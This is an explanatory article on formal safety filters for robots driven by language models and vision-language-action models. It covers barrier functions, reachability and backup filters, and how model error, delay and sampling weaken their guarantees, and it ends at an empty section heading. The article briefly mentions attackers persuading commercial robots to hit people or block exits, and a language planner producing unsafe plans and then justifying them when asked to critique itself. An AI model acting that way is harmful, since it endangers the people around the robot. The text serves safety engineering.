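# What a formal safety-filter guarantee certifies in a language-directed robot

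## What is a safety filter, and where does it sit in a robot that follows language?

A safety filter is a module between the part of a robot that chooses actions and the motors that carry them out. It checks every command against a safety condition that engineers wrote in advance. If the command meets the condition, the filter passes it unchanged; otherwise, the filter alters or replaces it. In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) reviewed the many versions of these filters and found that all of them have a monitor that evaluates the proposed command, an intervention scheme that changes it when necessary, and a fallback policy, which is a control rule whose only purpose is to keep the robot out of forbidden states.

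Control engineers developed safety filters for aircraft, cars and spacecraft. The filters are now also used on robots that take instructions in ordinary language, and papers on those robots often describe the result as formally or provably safe. This description refers to a theorem of the form "if these conditions hold, the robot never enters a forbidden state". The theorem assumes the conditions and does not prove them. Identifying them requires knowing what the filter receives and what it computes.

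### From an instruction to the motors

Suppose someone tells a household robot "bring me the mug". In one common design, a language planner (a language model with a list of the robot's skills) breaks the instruction into steps: drive to the kitchen, find the mug, grasp it, drive back, hand it over. Conventional motion software then turns each step into speeds for the wheels and joints. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot of this type, a small wheeled vehicle whose planner writes calls to ready-made functions, such as "goto" with the name of a place.

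The alternative is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that maps camera images and the instruction directly to robot motions. It need not produce a list of steps that people can read. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) traces the development of VLAs from the RT series, which encoded robot actions as tokens (the units in which language models produce text), to later systems such as OpenVLA and the π models.

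Both designs end in a motion command, for instance a target velocity for each joint, and the filter usually acts on this command. In *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), the filter checks each action that the VLA proposes, at every time step, and changes it as little as the safety condition allows. If the mug stands behind a vase and the proposed motion would swing the robot's elbow into the vase, the filter returns a slower or slightly deflected motion. The motors execute that motion, and the cycle starts again with fresh measurements. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) describes an architecture in which the language model revises goals every few seconds or minutes while the control loop beneath it runs in milliseconds, so the filter has to compute quickly.

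The planner and the filter both rely on perception, the planner to pick out the mug and the filter to work out how far the elbow is from the vase. *Intervention-Robust VLA* gives a typical safety measure, the distance between an ellipsoid around the robot's body and the *perceived* obstacle. The filter therefore doesn't account for a vase that the perception software has missed.

### What the filter computes with

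The *state* is the list of numbers used to predict what the robot will do next. For a car approaching a junction, it is roughly the car's speed and its distance to the line, but not its colour. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a model vehicle on a small race track whose state has five numbers: two position coordinates, heading, speed and rate of turn. A robot arm needs an angle and a velocity for every joint, plus the positions of anything it must not hit.

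A *command* is what the controller can set directly, within the limits of the motors. A car driver's command is the pressure on the pedal. The driver cannot directly set the car's position, for example to ten metres further back, and much of the theory exists because of this limit. Wang and colleagues' vehicle can change its speed by at most one metre per second each second, so a danger half a second ahead may already be unavoidable.

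The *dynamics model* is the equation that predicts how the state changes under a command. Drivers use a crude one when they assume that doubling their speed quadruples their braking distance. That rule works well on dry asphalt and badly on ice. Filters have the same weakness. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) warns that when a real system deviates significantly from its model, the guarantees derived from that model are invalid.

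The *state estimate* is what the sensors and perception software report about the robot and the scene, which may differ from what is there. A fuel gauge gives a state estimate, and the estimate can be wrong if the gauge sticks. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) give a robotic example in *Physical AI*, where a closed gripper is evidence, but not proof, that the robot is holding the mug. A camera image may show the mug's shape well enough but leave its weight and friction uncertain.

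Two sets of states are easy to confuse. The *constraint set* contains every state that the written rules allow. If the rule is "do not touch the wall", a car two feet from the wall is in the constraint set even at 100 miles per hour, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, although no brakes could stop it in time. The *certified set* contains only the allowed states from which the filter can keep the robot within the rules indefinitely, given the dynamics model and the motor limits. A robot base that can brake at one metre per second squared needs half a metre to stop from one metre per second, and an eighth of a metre from half that speed. The slower robot is therefore inside the certified set when it is thirty centimetres from the vase, and the faster one is outside it, although neither has broken a rule. In Wang and colleagues' plots for the race track, the certified region likewise pulls in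 from the edges of the track as speed rises.

Papers use the term "safe set" inconsistently. Hsu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues use it for the smaller set, while *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the larger one. A reader who sees the claim that a robot "stays in the safe set" has to check how the paper defines the term.

The filter's designers want to prove *forward invariance*, which means that a robot that starts in the certified set never leaves it. A robot can satisfy this by never moving, and Hsu and colleagues recall early self-driving cars that took the off-ramp after failing to find a safe gap in moderately busy traffic. It is harder to certify a set large enough for the robot to do useful work.

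All the rules so far are *geometric constraints*, which limit positions, distances, angles or speeds, such as keeping ten centimetres from the vase or keeping the hand below half a metre per second. A *semantic hazard* depends on what objects are, what they contain, who is present or what happens later. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, imagine a chatbot that tells a child to put a bowl in the microwave, and the child picks a metal one. A robot arm given the same job could move slowly, smoothly and without collisions, and still put a metal bowl in the microwave. A filter whose state consists of joint angles and distances can't detect this hazard, because that state doesn't include what the bowl is made of. Bajcsy and Fisac add that people would struggle to list all such constraints by hand.

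### The main kinds of filter

A *control barrier function* (CBF) is a score that the filter calculates from the robot's state. It is positive inside the certified set and zero at the edge. The filter limits how fast the score can fall, and tightens that limit as the score nears zero, so that it never becomes negative. In each cycle, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the command closest to the proposed one that respects this limit. The resulting corrections are smooth and take little computation. Finding a valid CBF is harder, and Wang and colleagues note that no universal formula exists. Distance to an obstacle works for some robots, but Kim and colleagues caution that a geometric constraint alone need not guarantee that any available command can prevent a later violation. For example, a car travelling at 100 miles per hour can still be some distance from a wall when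 it is too late to brake.

*Reachability analysis* determines from which states some choice of commands can still keep the robot out of forbidden states. The Hamilton-Jacobi version treats this as a pursuit game, in which the controller tries to avoid the forbidden states and an opponent picks the worst disturbance the model allows, such as a gust of wind or a worn motor. The solution is the largest set of states that can be certified as safe, so a filter that uses it need not override the planner until the robot reaches the edge of that set. However, the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six, and an arm with seven joints has fourteen, without counting those needed for objects such as the vase. Learned approximations can handle more variables, but Hsu and colleagues warn that a filter with a neural network as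 its monitor has no guarantee without further analysis. Another branch of the method computes the set of all states the robot could be in after a given time and encloses it in simple shapes. This scales much better, but the shapes overestimate the set, and the excess can build up over the prediction.

*Predictive and backup filters* do not need a full description of the certified set. They keep an escape manoeuvre ready, such as braking to a standstill. Before passing a command, the filter simulates it followed immediately by the manoeuvre. If the simulated robot comes to rest without breaking a rule, the command goes through. Otherwise the robot carries out the manoeuvre approved one cycle earlier, which is still available. Kim and colleagues compare several variants. Model predictive shielding tests a switch to the manoeuvre one cycle ahead, while gatekeeper searches for the latest moment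 at which the switch would still work. Kim and colleagues also find that these filters can be too cautious. They test the escape manoeuvre rather than the planned route, so they may block a harmless command. Predictive filters compute a new short escape plan in every cycle instead of relying on a fixed one. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates one on a driver-assistance problem, with the aim of letting human drivers and learned controllers operate systems where mistakes have serious consequences.

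*Plan-level filters* sit higher up and check the language planner's list of steps before the robot moves. They use temporal logic, a formal language for rules about order and time, such as "never enter the bedroom" or "always close the fridge before leaving the kitchen". Software turns the rules into an automaton, a kind of diagram of the permitted sequences, and checks the plan against it. Ravichandran and colleagues' system, RoboGuard, replaces a plan that fails with one that satisfies the rules. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a gate that first decides whether to authorise a task and then checks each sequence of actions.

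A robot whose plan is approved at this level could still knock over a vase with its elbow. *SafeInferCom* (2026) states that its guarantee is relative to the task description the verifier receives. The guarantee excludes failures of perception, physical execution and grounding, which is the step that links a word such as "mug" to an object in the room. *GARV* (2026) calls this kind of result a "model-relative certificate". The term also fits the certificates of motion-level filters, which are relative to a dynamics model and a set of rules.

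### Why designers filter a planner that they do not trust

Nobody can prove much about the language model itself. Du and Chan list the difficulties of putting one in a control loop: the same prompt can yield different outputs, some outputs are plausible but wrong, and the models have no stability properties of their own. In *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) raise similar concerns about data-driven controllers in general and also conclude that a formal check should run alongside the controller. Malicious users are another risk. Ravichandran and colleagues cite attacks in which people persuaded commercial robots to collide with humans or block emergency exits.

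A language model could review the plan. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that a language model used as a judge caught up to 90% of the faults in plans and raised no false alarms. Such a review is useful, but it does not prove that a plan is safe. The survey objects that a model that generates unsafe plans can also justify them when it criticises itself.

A safety filter avoids the problem by leaving the planner out of the proof. The theorem holds for any incoming command, whether it comes from a sound plan, a hallucination or an attacker. The filter can also protect a human pilot who has lost consciousness. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. A filter called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level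 and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues, who describe the incident, stress that such a system is built independently of the controller it supervises. Verifying the filter gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat the verification when the controller changes.

The method's main strength for language-directed robots is that a laboratory can replace its VLA with a newer one and keep the proof. RoboGuard's theorem, likewise, holds "regardless of the proposed plan". Without a filter, a safety proof for the mug robot would have to cover everything a very large neural network might do in response to any sentence and any image, and no one knows how to write that proof.

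One drawback of this arrangement, and the starting point of *Intervention-Robust VLA*, is that a filter's corrections can push a VLA into situations unlike those in its training demonstrations. The vase stays intact, but the robot may never deliver the mug. A less obvious drawback is that the filter usually has no information about the task, because it doesn't need any. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) notes that robots now accept almost any instruction, while their filters remain tied to specific safety specifications. If two instructions lead to the same joint velocities in the same state, an ordinary filter treats them identically, whatever the speaker wanted.

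The planner is the only part of the system that the proof makes no assumptions about. The dynamics model must still describe the robot, and the state estimate must match the room closely enough. The robot must start inside the certified set, its motors must carry out the filter's commands on time, and the rules must specify the states that people actually want to avoid. A common objection is that work of this kind promises "absolute safety", which Hsu and colleagues call a fundamental misinterpretation. They say a guarantee establishes the conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a specified class of failures.

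## What does the theorem prove?

The best-known theorem about safety filters concerns control barrier functions. Its proof is short and requires little more than the idea of a derivative. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) presents the modern version for cars that keep their distance and stay in lane. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) restates it in a survey that also covers walking robots.

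### The barrier condition

The dynamics model has to take a particular form:

x′ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here x is the state, u is the command, and x′ is the rate at which the state changes. f(x) describes how the state changes without a command, as when a rolling base keeps rolling, and g(x) describes the effect of the command in each state. The command must come from U, the set of commands the motors can deliver. Both f and g must be locally Lipschitz, which means they have no jumps or infinitely steep changes.

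The designers then choose a smooth function h of the state. The set they hope to certify, C, consists of all states with h(x) ≥ 0, and its edge is where h(x) = 0. As the robot moves, h changes at a rate h′, which the chain rule gives as the gradient of h multiplied by x′. Since x′ contains the command, h′ usually does too, and the filter can influence it. The filter enforces

h′ ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, often just a constant times h. At the edge of C, therefore, h may not fall at all. The function h counts as a control barrier function if every state in C, and in a region around it, leaves at least one command in U that satisfies this inequality.

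Earlier barrier methods required h′ ≥ 0 everywhere. If h is the distance to a vase, an arm following that rule could never move closer to the vase, even from across the room. For this reason, Ames and colleagues relaxed the requirement in a 2016 paper.

If the planner proposes a command p, the filter's optimisation problem is:

minimise ‖u − p‖² subject to h′ ≥ −α(h), with u in U

Because h′ depends linearly on u, this is a quadratic program under the usual motor limits, and standard software solves it very fast. The 2016 paper cites experiments that solved related programs 200 to 1,000 times a second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale cars.

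### An arm approaches a vase

Suppose that an arm moves straight towards a vase at distance d, and that the designers want at least 0.10 m between them at all times. They set h = d − 0.10. Their model assumes that the arm always moves at exactly the commanded speed v, so d′ = −v, and therefore h′ = −v as well. With α(h) = 2h, the barrier condition becomes −v ≥ −2h, or

v ≤ 2h

At d = 0.30 m, h is 0.20 and the speed limit is 0.40 m/s. At 0.15 m the limit is 0.10 m/s, and at 0.10 m it is zero. The quadratic program is trivial here, because the filter outputs the lower of the planner's speed and the limit. If the planner commands a steady 0.20 m/s, the filter does nothing until the arm is 0.20 m from the vase, and then slows it down.

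To check that the arm never crosses the margin, multiply h by e²ᵗ. The derivative of the product is (h′ + 2h)e²ᵗ, and the filter keeps h′ + 2h from going negative. The product therefore never decreases, which means that

h(t) ≥ h(0)e⁻²ᵗ

If h(0) is positive, the right-hand side always stays positive. An arm that starts 0.30 m from the vase and always approaches at the speed limit is 0.127 m away after one second and 0.104 m away after two. It keeps getting closer but never reaches 0.10 m.

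This argument is a special case of the comparison lemma. The lemma compares h with a quantity y that starts at the same value and falls as fast as the condition allows, so y′ = −α(y). At any given value, h falls no faster than y does, so h stays at or above y. The quantity y cannot cross zero because its rate of fall is zero there.

Nagumo's theorem, from the 1940s, gives an even shorter proof. It applies to a set C defined by a smooth function h whose gradient is never zero on the edge. Such a set is forward invariant exactly when h′ ≥ 0 at every point of the edge. The barrier condition ensures this, because h = 0 on the edge, so α(h) = 0 and the condition reduces to h′ ≥ 0. A robot can only leave C through the edge, and the filter has removed the commands that lead outwards there.

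The proof fails without the requirement about the gradient. The function h = (d − 0.10)³ describes the same margin, since it is positive, zero and negative in the same places as d − 0.10. Its derivative is −3(d − 0.10)²v, which is zero at the margin for any speed v, so an arm moving straight through the margin at full speed would pass the edge test.

### What the conclusion covers

Ames and colleagues state the full theorem in their 2019 survey. If h is a control barrier function with a non-zero gradient on the edge of C, then any Lipschitz continuous controller that picks only permitted commands keeps the robot in C, provided that the robot starts there. Because the theorem covers any such controller, designers can leave the planner out of the proof.

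The continuity requirement is harder to meet, since a language planner's command can change from one instant to the next. In the vase example this does no harm, because the arm's position does not jump when the command does, so the inequality carries over from one stretch of smooth motion to the next. In general, though, proving anything about the model requires a well-defined solution, and the 2016 paper guarantees invariance only for as long as a solution exists. Its proof that the quadratic program gives a continuous controller also leaves out motor limits, and with those limits added, continuity was "not currently assured".

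Conversely, if C is closed and bounded, and some smooth enough controller can keep the robot inside it, then h satisfies the barrier condition on C for some α. So looking for barrier functions does not, in principle, rule out any such set, though designers may restrict the robot more than necessary by choosing too strict an α.

The theorem also covers a robot that is slightly outside C. Since h is negative there, −α(h) is positive and the condition forces h to rise. At d = 0.08 m, the vase rule gives v ≤ −0.04, so the arm must back away at four centimetres per second or more. The survey notes that this helps when noise or modelling errors push a robot out of C. But a robot that starts outside C has already broken the rule, and the theorem only guarantees that it moves back toward C.

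None of this implies that the robot will complete its task, because forward invariance is a *safety* property. The survey takes this term from the theory of computer programs, where a safety property means that bad things do not happen and a *liveness* property means that good things eventually do.

### Why a rule on distance is not enough

The model d′ = −v assumes that motors can change the arm's speed instantly. If we replace v ≤ 2h with v ≤ 10h, the same proof still works, but the speed limit at 0.30 m becomes 2 m/s. An arm that can brake at 2 m/s² would need 1 m to stop from that speed.

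The stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a is the braking deceleration. At 1 m/s with braking of 2 m/s², that is 0.25 m. If the arm is moving towards the vase at 1 m/s from 0.30 m away, it is in the constraint set with 0.20 m to spare. But even if it brakes at once, it will stop 0.05 m from the vase, inside the 0.10 m margin, and no filter can prevent this. Hobbs and colleagues call the corresponding states of a car heading for a wall "inevitable collision states".

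The original proof fails once the command is an acceleration u between −2 and 2 m/s². The state then has two numbers, d and v, and the model is d′ = −v and v′ = u. The derivative of h = d − 0.10 is still −v, but this no longer contains the command. In any given state, the condition h′ ≥ −2h therefore holds for every command or for none. At 0.30 m and 1 m/s it becomes −1 ≥ −0.4, which is false, so the quadratic program has no solution. h is therefore no longer a control barrier function, although the rule about the vase has not changed.

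The remedy is to subtract the stopping distance. For an arm moving towards the vase, let

b = d − 0.10 − v²/4

Full braking keeps b constant, because the arm's distance from the vase and its stopping distance shrink at the same rate. A permitted command therefore exists at every state where b ≥ 0. At 1 m/s the arm must be at least 0.35 m from the vase, and at 0.30 m it may move at up to 0.89 m/s. The states where b ≥ 0 form the certified set, and any other states that keep the 0.10 m margin belong only to the constraint set. Hobbs and colleagues derive a similar function for the car and the wall, and note that it gives the largest set that any controller could keep safe.

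Ames and colleagues' 2019 survey turns this into a general method. Designers pick an evasive manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving, simulate it from a given state, and define the barrier function at that state as the smallest margin during the manoeuvre. For the arm under full braking, the margin is smallest where the arm stops, and that margin is b. Designers do not have to know beforehand that the manoeuvre works, because a poor one makes the certified set small or empty but does not produce a false certificate. Computing the barrier function is difficult, since few robots allow a formula as simple as b, and numerical methods become harder to use as the number of state variables grows.

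The simpler rule v ≤ 2h can still hold for a robot with limited brakes. An arm that follows the limit exactly has to decelerate at twice its speed, so at 0.40 m/s it needs 0.8 m/s². Brakes of 2 m/s² are enough up to 1 m/s. The vase rule is therefore sound for this arm if the arm never exceeds 1 m/s and starts within the limit, which is 0.40 m/s at 0.30 m.

The 2016 paper demonstrates the problem with an adaptive cruise control that must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. In the first simulation, a car travelling at 18 m/s starts 150 m behind one travelling at 10 m/s. The controller keeps the required gap, as the theorem implies, but its acceleration and braking exceed typical comfort limits because the model doesn't limit the wheel force. Accounting for force limits requires new barrier functions, which the paper then constructs. It described the general problem of designing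 barrier functions under such limits, when the command does not appear in h′, as an open question. Ten years later, Kim and colleagues still describe constructing barrier functions under motor limits as the method's main difficulty.

When there are several rules, each may permit some commands while no single command satisfies all of them. Suppose a mobile robot has a vase ahead and a trolley following close behind. The rule about the vase requires braking at 1.5 m/s² or more, and the rule about the trolley forbids braking harder than 1 m/s². Both barrier functions are valid on their own, yet the program has no solution. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (2022) deals with such combinations and includes a remark that also applies to single rules. Its invariance lemma establishes only that the robot stays in the set that the functions define, which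 guarantees safety only if that set lies inside the set of states that the designers consider safe.

### The proof by induction

Filters that check whole plans need a different proof. According to *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025), which proposes formal analysis, much earlier work on robots controlled by language models relied on testing or on checks after the fact. Reachability-based planners for arms, ground robots and drones already had a standard safety argument, which also justifies the predictive and backup filters.

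A computer can only check a plan of finite length. *Bridging the Gap Between Safety and Real-Time Performance in Receding-Horizon Trajectory Design* (2018) states that a plan's safety up to time T does not imply safety after T. If the robot has not found another safe plan by then, it must already have stopped. The planner therefore accepts a new plan only if the plan ends in a safe stop and its reachable set never touches an obstacle. The reachable set contains every state the robot could be in under the disturbances that the model admits.

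The proof is by induction over planning cycles. The robot starts either standing still in a safe place or with an accepted plan. Suppose it has an accepted plan at the start of some cycle. The check has covered that whole plan, including the stop at its end. During the cycle, the robot follows the first part of the plan while the computer looks for a new one that begins where the robot will be when the cycle ends. If a new plan passes the check, the robot switches to it. If none does, the robot follows the rest of the old plan and stops, and "stay here" then serves as its accepted plan until a new one passes. In both cases the robot begins the next cycle with an accepted plan, so it always has one and never hits an obstacle.

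Suppose the arm is 0.60 m from the vase and moving towards it at 0.6 m/s, and the planner must produce a new plan every half second. One candidate plan is to keep that speed for half a second and then brake at 2 m/s². The arm would travel 0.30 m before braking and 0.09 m while braking, stopping 0.21 m from the vase, so the planner accepts the plan. During the next half second, the planner tests another plan of the same kind. This one would start 0.30 m from the vase and move the arm 0.39 m, so the arm would hit the vase, and the planner rejects the plan. If the planner finds no acceptable plan in time, the arm brakes as planned and stops 0.21 m from the vase.

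Published planners build the stop into every plan. *Reachability-based Trajectory Design with Neural Implicit Safety Constraints* (2023) defines each candidate trajectory for an arm to end at zero velocity. *Reachable Sets for Safe, Real-Time Manipulator Trajectory Design* (2020) also requires each plan to last at least as long as the planning cycle plus the time the arm needs to stop from its maximum joint speeds. The arm in the example needs 0.3 s to stop from 0.6 m/s, so with a planning cycle of 0.5 s its plans must cover at least 0.8 s.

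Milios and colleagues use the same induction for a predictive filter, but every plan must end in a *terminal set* instead of a stop. A terminal set is a set of states in which some simple controller can keep the system indefinitely. Their proof that a valid plan always exists gets from one cycle to the next by explicitly assuming that the next cycle has at least one candidate plan that satisfies the constraints. They then discuss how to design the filter so that this assumption holds. A reader checking whether the guarantee applies to a particular robot should look at this design step, since the induction is routine.

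### When stopping is not safe

The induction holds only if the robot can stop with the brakes it has, the check covers the whole braking path, and the robot can stay stopped for as long as necessary without harm. The last condition is hard to meet when people and machines move around the robot. In *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (2019), a robot that finds no new plan brakes and stays stopped until it finds one. The "not-at-fault" guarantee in the title is weaker than a guarantee of no collisions, because a stationary robot cannot prevent someone from walking into it.

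Some machines cannot stop. A fixed-wing aeroplane has to keep flying, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circular holding pattern as its safe state. For a spacecraft, they suggest a safe orbit. A quadrotor can hover, and *Technical Report* (2019), on aggressive quadrotor flight, uses a stationary hover as the fallback because the vehicle can land vertically from there.

A balancing humanoid is more like the aeroplane than the arm on a table, because it falls over if it freezes its joints in mid-stride. Ames and colleagues note in their survey that a legged robot can fall dramatically if it misses a foothold by a few centimetres. The humanoid's fallback therefore has to be a manoeuvre, perhaps finishing the step and standing on both feet, and the designers must show that it succeeds from every state in which the filter might need it. Even standing is not a resting state in the proof's sense.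 A slight push can be enough to unbalance the robot, so a controller has to keep correcting its balance, which uses power, and the battery will run out. Hobbs and colleagues include fuel in their spacecraft's state and choose safe orbits that need no thrust. A humanoid that needs power to stand has no equivalent of these orbits unless it can sit down.

A wheeled robot can stop easily, but stopping may be the wrong thing to do. If it stops in a doorway, it breaks no rule about distance or speed, but it blocks the exit in a fire. Designers can exclude doorways from the permitted stopping places. The filter will then let the robot enter a doorway only with a plan that ends on the other side, so the robot has to wait if someone is standing there. But this works only for the bad stopping places that the designers thought of.

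### The premises

Between them, the two proofs rest on eight premises:

1. The dynamics model is right. When the filter commands 0.20 m/s, the arm moves at 0.20 m/s.
2. Disturbances stay within the assumed bound. The vase proof assumes that there are none, while *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a robot with disturbances still stays in a somewhat larger set.
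3. The state estimate is right. The d in the formula is the actual distance to the vase.
4. The constraint set is the one people want, and the certified set lies inside it. If h measures only the distance from the gripper, the elbow is unprotected.
5. The robot starts safely, either with h ≥ 0 or with an accepted plan.
6. The program always has a solution. In every certified state, at least one command within the motor limits satisfies all the rules together.
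7. The fallback is safe, and the robot can stay in it for as long as necessary.
8. The computation finishes in time, and the motors carry out the result before the situation has changed much.

A filter based on a barrier function depends mainly on the sixth premise. A filter that checks whole plans depends mainly on the seventh, because it can fall back on an old plan when it finds no new one. Both also depend on all the other premises.

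The theorem proves that the state stays in the set if all the premises hold. Engineers can prove some of the premises mathematically before the robot is switched on, such as that b always leaves a permitted command, given the model. They need measurements to check whether the model describes the arm, and judgement to decide whether 0.10 m is the right margin. The proof is part of what Hobbs and colleagues call *verification*, which means checking whether engineers built the system correctly. They distinguish this from *validation*, which means checking whether engineers built the right system.

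The planner is not on the list, but the proof can still depend on it. In Du and Chan's architecture, the language model can adjust constraints, thresholds and controller gains as well as goals, so its mistakes affect the part of the system that the proof covers. Their stability result for this arrangement assumes a bound on the language model's errors, and they call it "a design template, not a theorem".

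The theorem's guarantee applies only if all eight premises hold. If seven hold but the state estimate is wrong by 15 centimetres, the theorem no longer applies. The arm may well miss the vase anyway, but only because of luck or some other safeguard. The premises can also be less reliable together than individually. If each holds on 99 errands out of 100, all eight hold together on at least 92, and the theorem can't support a higher figure without further information. If the arm crossed the 0.10 m margin, at least one of the premises was false.

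## What remains of the guarantee if the robot moves differently from its model?

The vase proof uses the model d′ = −v, in which the arm moves at exactly the commanded speed. Designers of filters for real robots often make similar simplifications, assuming that the motors follow every velocity command at once, that the arm carries nothing, that the wheels never slip and that commands arrive without delay. The filter calculates h′ from the simplified model, so the real h may fall faster than calculated. How far the robot can then stray depends on the kind of error.

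### Drift, load and delay

Suppose a badly calibrated motor lets the arm drift towards the vase at up to 0.05 m/s on top of the commanded speed. The filter still enforces v ≤ 2h, but the real arm only satisfies

h′ ≥ −2h − 0.05

Let z = h + 0.025. Then z′ ≥ −2z, which is the original barrier condition with z in place of h, so z never becomes negative. The theorem therefore still gives a bound, though a weaker one:

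h ≥ −0.025 m

The arm may come within 7.5 cm of the vase instead of 10 cm. This loss of margin equals the drift divided by the factor in α, so the steeper rule v ≤ 10h would lose only half a centimetre. However, a steep rule works poorly when there is delay.

Suppose the planner asks for a steady 0.5 m/s under v ≤ 10h, and each command takes 0.1 s to reach the motors. The filter begins to slow the arm at h = 0.05 m. The arm covers those 5 cm before the first slower command takes effect, and it travels another 2.5 cm before it stops. The filter in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) compensates by predicting the state at the time the command will take effect. It can't cancel commands it has already sent, so the proof has to assume that the robot stays safe while carrying them out. Prediction errors also weaken the result, and large ones enlarge the set in which the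 robot is sure to stay.

A load changes g(x), the term that describes the effect of a command. An arm that can brake at 2 m/s² is on the edge of the certified set when it is 0.35 m from the vase and moving toward it at 1 m/s. If the arm carries a full watering can that raises the moving mass by 30%, the same motor force brakes it at only 1.54 m/s². It then needs 0.325 m to stop and ends up 2.5 cm from the vase instead of 10 cm. Unlike a constant drift, this error grows with the braking command. Wheel slip has a similar effect on a mobile base, because the wheels slow down as commanded while the base keeps sliding.

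### Commands held between updates

Even with a perfect model, the filter runs differently on a computer than it does in the proof. The proof assumes that the filter corrects the command continuously, but a real filter holds each command until the next cycle.

Even with no delay, the arm can cross the margin under the same limit, v ≤ 10h, if each command is held for 0.2 s. At h = 0.05 m the limit is 0.5 m/s. At that speed the arm travels 0.10 m before the next update, which leaves it at h = −0.05 m, five centimetres from the vase. The command satisfied the barrier condition when the filter computed it, and the continuous-time proof is still valid. The next command moves the arm back by 0.10 m. If the planner keeps commanding motion toward the vase, the arm swings back and forth across the margin.

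Under a rule of the form v ≤ ah, an arm moving at the limit multiplies h by 1 − aT in each cycle of length T, so h stays non-negative as long as aT is at most 1. The steep rule, v ≤ 10h, therefore needs an update at least every 0.1 s, and v ≤ 2h at least every 0.5 s. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024) derives a limit on the sampling time for a broader class of systems.

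Updating faster usually helps, but in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024) simulated a filtered system that left its safe set despite a thousand updates a second. The system was a simple model fitted to data from a real quadrotor. At certain states, the command momentarily has no effect on h′. The barrier condition then holds for every command, and the filter passes whatever the controller proposes. That command still moves the robot until the next update, and near the edge of the set the filter may be unable to undo its effect. One of their remedies is to blend in a known safe controller near such states. They add that preserving the original guarantee exactly would require solving the quadratic program infinitely fast.

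Filters that simulate whole manoeuvres, such as the model predictive shielding that Kim and colleagues review, are less exposed to this problem because their check includes the time between updates. But the check depends on the model being right for the whole manoeuvre.

### A bound that grows with the disturbance

The drift calculation is a simple case of *input-to-state safety*, which *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) introduced for barrier functions. Disturbances may push a robot out of C, so the theorem guarantees only that the robot stays in a larger set. This set grows with the disturbance and shrinks back to C when the disturbance disappears. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) applies the same framework to commands held between updates. In the sampling example, the held speed exceeds the limit by up to 1 m/s at the end of the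 cycle. Dividing by 10, as before, gives the bound h ≥ −0.10 m. The arm reached h = −0.05 m, so the bound is correct but loose.

Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, consider a disturbance of size at most δ that adds to the command. Let G be the strength with which the command affects h′. Their filter enforces a stricter condition on the model:

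h′ ≥ −α(h) + G²/ε

The disturbance can lower the real h′ by at most Gδ. Since G²/ε − Gδ is never less than −εδ²/4, the real system satisfies h′ ≥ −α(h) − εδ²/4. If α(h) = ah, the result is

h ≥ −εδ²/(4a)

A smaller ε tightens the bound and makes the robot more cautious. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) lets ε vary with h, so designers can require more caution near the edge of the safe set than far from it.

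Alan and colleagues tested this on a full-size lorry without a trailer. It followed a recorded vehicle that braked hard, and h was the distance between them minus the distance required at their current speeds. The model assumed that the lorry accelerates exactly as commanded. An ordinary barrier filter kept the required distance in simulation but consistently failed to on the road, because the real acceleration lagged behind the command and differed from it by up to about 4 m/s². When the team added this recorded error to the simulation, the filter failed there too.

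They then assumed a disturbance of up to 4.5 m/s² and ran the stricter filter three times at each of nine settings. Five settings kept h above zero in every run. The following distance at a steady 16 m/s was supposed to be 25 m, and the last column shows how much each setting added to it.

| Setting of ε | Guaranteed lowest h | Measured lowest h | Added following distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.8 | −40.50 m | 22.09 m | 25.43 m |
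| Constant, 4 | −202.50 m | 1.02 m | 4.69 m |
| Constant, 5 | −253.13 m | −0.45 m | 3.54 m |
| Varying with h, 0.5 at the edge | −4.38 m | 0.35 m | 4.70 m |

A guarantee that a lorry will fall short of its required distance by no more than 202 m is useless, and Alan and colleagues call the bounds for constant ε "nearly meaningless". Letting ε vary tightens the bounds greatly at a similar following distance. But the required distance shrinks to 2 m when both vehicles stand still, so neither a bound of −4.38 m nor the tightest bound among the nine settings, −3.80 m, rules out a collision. The evidence that the lorry kept its distance comes from the measurements, not the theorem.

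A robot can cross h = 0 without colliding. In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a quadrotor flew through a cluttered hallway with a filter that combined many obstacle constraints into a single function h. During the flight, h fell slightly below zero, which the paper attributes to modelling errors and changing observations, but the quadrotor never violated any of the original constraints. The combined function was stricter than those constraints at those moments, which left enough margin for the error.

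### Filters that model only part of the robot

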